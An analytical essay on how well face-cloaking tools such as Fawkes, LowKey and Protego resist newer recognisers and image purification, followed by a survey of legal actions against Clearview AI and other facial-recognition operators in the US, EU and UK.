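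Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect this protection to last, because a perfect recogniser should report the new face as a different person. That argument is sound for a complete replacement, but PerceptFace keeps the new face as similar to the original as possible, and it measures identity with one extractor, ArcFace. A later recogniser might detect a resemblance that ArcFace misses. The user also has to accept a picture of somebody who is not quite them, which may suit a group photo but hardly a portrait.

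### Fawkes and LowKey on later systems

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested older tools on two commercial services, Amazon's and Face++. They cloaked photos with Fawkes at its mid setting, OPOM, and AMT-GAN, which adds make-up, then compared the cloaked copies with the originals. Most of the similarity scores were above the matching thresholds, which the researchers give as 80% for Amazon and 74% for Face++. OPOM protected people least and AMT-GAN most. In 2020, Shan and colleagues had reported complete success for Fawkes on both services.

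Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to updates by the companies. Their test can't establish that, because they had no earlier results for the same photos. LowKey's developers had also found in 2021 that Fawkes was weak against Amazon's service. Comparing a cloaked photo with its original is also the hardest test for a cloak, since the pose, lighting and expression are identical. When Lagogiannis and colleagues ran this kind of test, ArcFace matched 97% of LowKey's photos to their originals, but only 12% of LowKey's pairs of different photos. The commercial results are therefore most relevant to someone whose original picture is already in the gallery.

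Ordinary image handling also weakens the older cloaks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues selected 100 photos on which the cloaking tools had worked well, then applied light JPEG compression or random noise. Fawkes and OPOM both lost protection, while AMT-GAN's make-up withstood the compression.

A cloaked photo's embedding can also still contain much of the real face. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) reports generating new faces using only the embeddings of photos cloaked with Fawkes at the mid setting. Many of these faces still passed as the original person on MobileFace, a small recogniser for phones.

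Image generators can help an operator more directly, by cleaning the photo. A diffusion model adds random noise until it swamps the cloak, then removes the noise step by step to rebuild the picture. *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models (2024)* compares several such methods on seven kinds of protective noise. In most settings they restored the person's likeness better than simpler processing did, though some invented details or left too much of the protective noise in place. That noise was meant to stop image generators from learning a face. The 2026 test by Zhang, Yang and colleagues is closer evidence for facial recognition, and in it Fawkes gave little protection after restoration.

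The same effect can undermine protective tools built on diffusion models. According to *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification*, one of them, DiffProtect, does not account for the tendency of the model's noise-removal steps to remove the protection too.

### Adaptive operators and clean photos

Developers of the newer tools have mostly tested them against simple photo processing. Blurring, compression and resizing left Protego's recall almost unchanged. Wang, Yang and colleagues accept that an operator might weaken Protego by training a recogniser on cloaked photos, but they consider this impractical for a large search engine because somebody would have to label the photos by hand.

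In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided that work by cloaking photos that were already labelled with names. Protego's code is public, so an operator could do the same after computing a pattern for each person in the training photos. FaceCloak's code is also public. Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak against noise, blur, compression and changes in brightness and contrast, but not against a recogniser trained to resist it.

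The choice of recognisers also limits what these tests can show about the future. FaceCloak dates from 2026, but the ten recognisers in its tests use designs from roughly 2015 to 2021. AuraMask was tested on three, from 2015 to 2019. An operator who waits will have a newer recogniser. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured large losses of protection on modern recognisers, which is a reason to expect cloaks to protect less against it.

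A better cloak cannot stop a nearest-neighbour search from matching an uncloaked probe of Alice to an uncloaked gallery photo of her. Wang, Yang and colleagues varied the share of cloaked photos in Protego's gallery, but only for cloaked probes. The newer tools can help Alice when she posts a cloaked picture under a pseudonym and somebody uses it to look for her real name.

### The Fawkes app in 2026

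Fawkes was last updated in May 2022, but it remains the cloaking tool that ordinary people are most likely to come across. BGR recommended it to readers in early 2026 and repeated the 2020 claim that it was 100% effective against commercial services. BGR also mentioned the later trouble with Azure and warned that other companies may have learned to get around the cloaks.

BGR also says it is unclear whether Fawkes works against newer AI tools, some of which may be able to track people without seeing their faces. The tests above used recognisers built specifically for faces, so they do not show how cloaks affect general vision-language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Anyone who installs Fawkes today gets cloaks designed against recognisers from 2022 or earlier.

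## 2020 to 2026: consent, scraped photographs and the law

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues put their hopes in legislation because a law can make an operator delete a photo it already holds, which no cloak can do. Whether lawmakers should require this depends on what people agree to when they post a picture in public. The best evidence on whether operators would comply comes from the cases against Clearview AI since 2020.

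### What posting a photo permits

Hoan Ton-That told interviewers in early 2020 that Clearview had a right to public information under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Anyone may look at a public web page, and search engines copy and index such pages without asking the people who appear on them. On this argument, Clearview does the same with faces, and telling a customer what it found is a form of speech. If the law required consent for that, it would be hard to explain why newspaper archives and historians should be exempt.

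In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a US federal appeals court held in 2022 that scraping public profiles probably did not break the federal anti-hacking law. But the case was about access to web pages and did not settle what a company may do with the faces on them.

Critics reply that looking at a photo, copying it, and computing an embedding from it are different acts, and that agreeing to the first does not imply agreeing to the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity generalizes this reply. People share information in a particular setting, with expectations about where it will go, and a new use can violate their privacy by breaking those expectations even if the information was never secret. Someone who posts a holiday picture expects friends and perhaps some strangers to see it, but does not expect a stranger to use a photo of their face to find it and other pictures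 of them.

The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1989. It held that people have a privacy interest in the FBI's compiled criminal records, even though each conviction was already public in some courthouse, because a single computerised summary is very different from scattered files. Clearview also compiled photos that were already visible, and made it possible to find them all by face.

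Consent is also hard to infer because the person who posts a photo is often not the person in it. Friends, schools and employers post pictures of people who have no say, and many of those pictures went online long before anyone could search them by face.

Several laws distinguish between a photo and the biometric data extracted from it. The 2008 Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes photographs from its definition of a biometric identifier but includes scans of face geometry, which a company may not collect without written consent. California's privacy law exempts publicly available information, but not biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the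 EU's privacy regulators, advised in its guidelines on police face recognition that publishing a photo does not make public the biometric data that software can extract from it.

Courts have partly accepted the free-speech argument. In 2021, an Illinois judge agreed that computing a faceprint deserves some First Amendment protection, but found the state's consent requirement justified. In 2025, an Alberta court held that the province's privacy law restricted expression too broadly by requiring consent for most uses of information that people leave publicly accessible online, although a company would still need a reasonable purpose. The argument from public availability is therefore strong against broad consent rules that could also cover search engines, but much weaker against a narrow rule about computing face embeddings.

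### Cloaking as self-help

It seems unfair to make people who never agreed to be searchable do the work of preventing it. Cloaking requires them to install software, process every picture, accept the blemishes and ask friends to do the same, while the operator who profits from the photos does nothing. The protection also goes mainly to people with spare time and a suitable computer. These are strong objections to a policy that relies on cloaks, but not much of a reason for an individual to avoid them when nothing better is available.

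Finn Brunton and Nissenbaum defended such individuals in their book *Obfuscation* (2015), five years before Fawkes. They define obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. One of their examples is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that hides a person's real web searches among automatic ones. Their main argument is that people have little power over the companies that collect their data. People usually cannot refuse collection, see what happens to their data or afford to fight the company, so obfuscation may be one of the few forms of resistance open to them.

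Brunton and Nissenbaum also consider whether obfuscation is dishonest, wasteful or unfair to people who don't use it. The charge of dishonesty is weak against cloaking, because anyone who looks at the picture still sees the person, and the cloak misleads only a facial recognition operator who never asked for permission.

The charge that cloaking is unfair is harder to answer. Brunton and Nissenbaum ask whether everyone can use the same method and whether the user gains at other people's expense. Fawkes does well on the first question because it is free of charge, but it does badly on the second whenever the recognition system returns a stranger's name in place of the user's.

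Bogdan Kulynych, Rebekah Overdorf and colleagues (2020) developed a related idea in *POTs*, short for protective optimization technologies. The paper addresses systems that serve their owner's goal but harm other people, such as a navigation app that sends heavy traffic through a small town to save its users a few minutes. Designers often propose making such systems fairer from within, which works only if the owner is willing. Kulynych and colleagues argue that the people affected should have tools to correct, shift or expose the harm from outside, without the owner's cooperation.

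Cloaks fit this description, and they can expose a harm even if the technology does not last. Fawkes drew much press attention to scraping in 2020, and would have even if it had failed on every commercial service. Nobody seems to have measured whether that attention led to any legislation. A cloak can also shift harm onto someone else while protecting its user, so obfuscation is easiest to defend as self-help when the cloak leaves the operator with no match at all.

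### Illinois: consent, opt-outs and shares in Clearview

BIPA puts pressure on companies because it lets individuals sue. A person can claim $1,000 if a company broke the law through negligence, or $5,000 if it did so recklessly or on purpose, according to a US federal appeals court opinion, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026). Facebook paid $650 million to settle a BIPA case over its face-tagging system, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million and Snap $35 million.

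The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview under the same law and settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. Clearview's customers had included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. Hamilton writes that since the settlement, if not earlier, its only customers have been government agencies and their contractors. This is a considerable success because a shop can no longer use Clearview to identify a customer from a security video, and the restriction protects people whether or not they have clean photos online.

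The settlement left photographs in Clearview's gallery but required the company to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results by filling in a form and uploading a photo. Where new privacy laws in other states required it, Clearview has since extended the opt-out or stopped doing business. Residents of California and Virginia are covered, but as of July 2026 New Yorkers were not, although a biometric privacy bill had passed the state senate in June.

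An opt-out has some of the same weaknesses as a cloak. People have to know that the company exists, live in the right state, and repeat the process for every other operator. They also have to give a clean photo of themselves to the company they want to avoid. To block pictures of them that it scrapes later, Clearview presumably has to keep an embedding for comparison, so they remain in its records even after opting out.

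Cloaking could interfere with opting out. Suppose Alice sends in an uncloaked photo with an embedding at (0,0), and the company blocks every stored photo within a distance of 2. Her cloaked photos, at (9,0), are not blocked. This does no harm while the cloaks still work, but a newer extractor may place those photos close to her uncloaked one. She will then appear in searches again unless the company repeats the check after each upgrade.

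A separate group of lawsuits was brought on behalf of everyone in the United States whose biometric data Clearview held. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it settled by offering the equivalent of a 23% stake in itself. The trial court accepted an estimate that the company was worth about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The people in the case would receive money if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the settlement was approved.

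A law that relies on damages has limited force against a company that cannot pay them. If Clearview had negligently violated BIPA once for each of a million Illinois residents, it would owe $1 billion, more than four times its estimated value. A court could bankrupt the company but could not collect the full amount. The database might then be sold, unless a court ordered its deletion.

None of the eight people who originally represented the group agreed to the deal, so its lead lawyers found four replacements. Two members of the group, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. Public Citizen, the consumer organisation that represented them, argued that the settlement in effect made people endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would earn more if Clearview did more business. A bipartisan coalition of states supported the appeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric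 Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), the states wanted an injunction against using these people's biometric data, or at least a nationwide opt-out.

The appeals court cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, but on narrower grounds. Illinois residents were to receive ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody had negotiated solely for the people receiving one share. The court did not object to paying people with a stake in Clearview or to leaving the company's business unchanged.

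The court's reasons for allowing a settlement without an injunction are discouraging for anyone hoping to use existing US law to get their photos removed. The nationwide claim was for unjust enrichment, the allegation that Clearview had profited unfairly at people's expense. Hamilton called it speculative and noted that nobody had accused Clearview of anything beyond scraping and analysing pictures that were already public. The objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. The court wrote that it was up to legislatures to decide whether to restrict the business further. The case has gone back to the trial court, and any new settlement may differ from the old one.

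### The European fines

European law is much stricter on paper. The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, counts biometric data used for identification as sensitive, and can apply to companies outside the EU. Regulators in four countries have used it to fine Clearview:

| Country | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
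| France, for not complying | April 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million |

These add up to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to a joint investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon (2025) and Italy's IrpiMedia.

The French regulator told Clearview to stop collecting the data of people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it had, the part of the order that matters most for photos already collected. EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023) explains that Clearview had two months to prove that it had complied and sent nothing, which led to the additional penalty. Ton-That had said after the original fine that deleting the data of French residents was impossible because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is a French citizen. The order applied to people in France regardless of citizenship, but the practical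 difficulty is real because a gallery of faces and links does not reliably record where anyone lives.

If a company cannot separate the data it may keep from the data it must delete, that could also be a reason to stop collecting both. People can help the company find their records by sending a photo. But the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports that Clearview did not respond to two people who asked to see their data, and did not make it easy for people in the Netherlands to use their right to do so.

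The Dutch regulator attached further penalties to four orders that effectively required Clearview to end its current operations in the EU, according to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024). Clearview replied that the GDPR did not apply to it and that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", as quoted by Tech Monitor. It has been right about enforcement so far. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported that, three years after Italy's fine, a member of the Italian authority was still working with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) just to notify Clearview of it officially.

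Regulators have therefore considered pursuing the people who run the company. The Dutch authority said in 2024 that it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's managers personally liable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with prosecutors in Austria, where some violations of data protection law are crimes. If the case succeeded, executives could face prison, particularly if they travelled to Europe. The threat of prison might work where fines on the company have not, but it depends on a prosecutor taking up the case.

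The fines evidently did not stop Clearview from collecting images. The company claimed more than three billion when it first came to public attention in 2020, and noyb reported in 2025 that the company claimed more than 60 billion.

The European cases against Clearview may have kept it out of the European market. Meyer (2021), writing in Fortune, quotes the company as saying that it had never had a contract with any EU customer and was not available to any. Three months earlier, Sweden's data protection authority had fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without permission. The company's statement could still be true if those officers had no contract. The Swedish case worked better than those against Clearview because the organisation at fault was in Sweden. European regulators can stop a local police force from searching Clearview's gallery far more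 easily than they can make an American company remove Europeans from it. An American officer can therefore still search it for someone in Paris.

### The British dispute over jurisdiction

Clearview did contest one European decision, the £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice that the UK's Information Commissioner issued in May 2022. According to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*, the notice required Clearview to delete the data of people in the UK. More than four years later, the courts had not decided whether the Commissioner had the power to impose the fine or issue the notice.

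The UK GDPR covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023, a tribunal ruled that Clearview was outside the Commissioner's jurisdiction because its clients were foreign agencies doing police and national security work. A higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed that ruling in October 2025.

In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Williams, Church and Butler interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly. Software can monitor people by automatically collecting, sorting and storing their data so that somebody can profile them later, even if no human is watching. The law also applies to a company whose processing is related to monitoring by a client. The judges added that a private company is not exempt from the law merely because its clients do the work of a foreign state.

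Under this reasoning, any operator that stores embeddings of people in the UK for later searches could fall under the law, wherever it is based. However, the Upper Tribunal ruled only on jurisdiction. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal against the fine and the notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

Clearview then obtained permission to go to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, notes that the case concerns the reach of both the UK and the EU regulation. Clearview's written argument was not public, but Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes it from the submission of Privacy International, a charity that supports the Commissioner.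 Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour or that its processing relates to monitoring by its clients, and argues that services to foreign states fall outside the law in any case. Privacy International replies that if Clearview itself does the monitoring, its clients' status is irrelevant and the appeal must fail.

Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The claim is plausible if the company really cannot tell which faces belong to people in the UK, and it suggests that an enforceable deletion order would be far more powerful than a £7.5 million fine.

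No judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026. Even if the Commissioner wins, the lower tribunal must still hear the remaining appeal, and someone must then enforce the result in the United States. Anyone who cloaked their photos in 2022, hoping the protection would last until the notice took effect, would still be waiting.

### The EU's ban on scraping faces

The EU went further in its AI Act, which since 2 February 2025 has banned AI systems that build or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage". Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is the closest any major law has come to prohibiting Clearview's method outright. It applies whether or not people gave consent, and the people in the photos don't have to do anything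 to be covered.

First, the ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, which the European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 describe as gathering as many faces as possible without aiming at particular people. It does not cover someone who collects pictures of one chosen person, such as a stalker, although the GDPR may still apply. Fawkes was not designed to counter that threat either.

The ban also doesn't require operators to delete photos they have already collected. It covers systems that "create or expand" a database, so an operator that stopped scraping before February 2025 could apparently keep and search its existing database without violating this provision. Only the GDPR would require it to delete the older photos and their embeddings.

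The AI Act applies to companies that sell or operate AI systems in the EU, and to companies abroad if their systems' output is used there. An American company that scrapes pictures of Europeans and sells searches only to American police seems to meet neither condition. The GDPR can reach such a company because its scope depends on whose behaviour is monitored. The AI Act, though newer and more specific, may therefore be less effective than the GDPR against the operator that did most to inspire it. The AI Act also exempts activities that serve only national security, defence or military purposes.

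### Deleting the model as well as the photos

The FTC has tested a stronger form of deletion on Everalbum, a California company that ran Ever, a photo storage app that used face recognition to group pictures by person. Everalbum told users that face recognition would stay off unless they turned it on. According to the FTC, the company gave that choice only to users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the EU, and turned the feature on automatically for everyone else. The three states had biometric privacy laws and the EU had the GDPR, which suggests that such laws influence companies that want to do business there.

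Everalbum had also extracted millions of faces from users' photos to train recognition software that it sold to other businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but kept them. In a settlement that became final in May 2021, the FTC ordered it to delete those users' photos and videos, the face embeddings of users who had not given express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

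An order like this covers the stored pictures, which an operator could otherwise run through a newer extractor, and the embeddings, which would let it keep recognising people after the pictures were gone. Deleting the model protects the individual less, because an operator that still had Alice's photo could license another model and recognise her just as well. Deleting it is meant to take away what the company gained, so that breaking the rules is not profitable.

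Everalbum seems to have lost little. It paid no fine and had closed the Ever app in 2020. The company, by then called Paravision, said that before the deletion order it had already replaced its old model with one trained without Ever users' pictures.

The FTC's case also rested on broken promises to customers. Clearview made no promises to the people whose pictures it scraped, so that argument is harder to use against it. The FTC argued instead that a company's practices were unfair in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras wrongly flagged shoppers as suspected thieves. The December 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms built from them. American regulators can evidently order an American company to make such deletions without a federal biometric law. They have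 the reach over American companies that European regulators lack, but no general rule against scraping faces comparable to Europe's.

### Police and other government searches

Most American restrictions on Clearview do not stop it from serving government customers. BIPA does not apply to contractors working for Illinois state agencies or local governments. The ACLU settlement barred Clearview from serving Illinois agencies, including the police, but only for five years, until 2027. It did not bar the company from serving federal agencies.

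Those agencies were still buying in 2026. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was already using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations. Cushing and Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, list Clearview among the surveillance companies on which US immigration enforcement has spent heavily. These two uses illustrate why legislators disagree about a complete ban. Hamilton notes that the trial court worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity, but also recognised that Clearview's database had helped solve crimes and clear innocent people.

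Rules on scraping also have no effect on galleries that governments build from their own records, such as the driving-licence photos that Michigan police searched before they arrested Robert Williams. The law can restrict what officers do with a match from these galleries. When Williams settled his lawsuit against Detroit in June 2024, the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result.

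S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, reached a similar conclusion from the US Constitution in November 2026. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. Meredith ruled that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and allowed Osorio's lawsuit against the detective to continue.

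A rule like this protects people a cloak cannot help, including a stranger the software mistakes for somebody else. But it takes effect only after the search, and it relies on officers to follow it. According to Osorio's complaint, the police department already had a policy that a match was only a lead and could not establish a suspect's identity.
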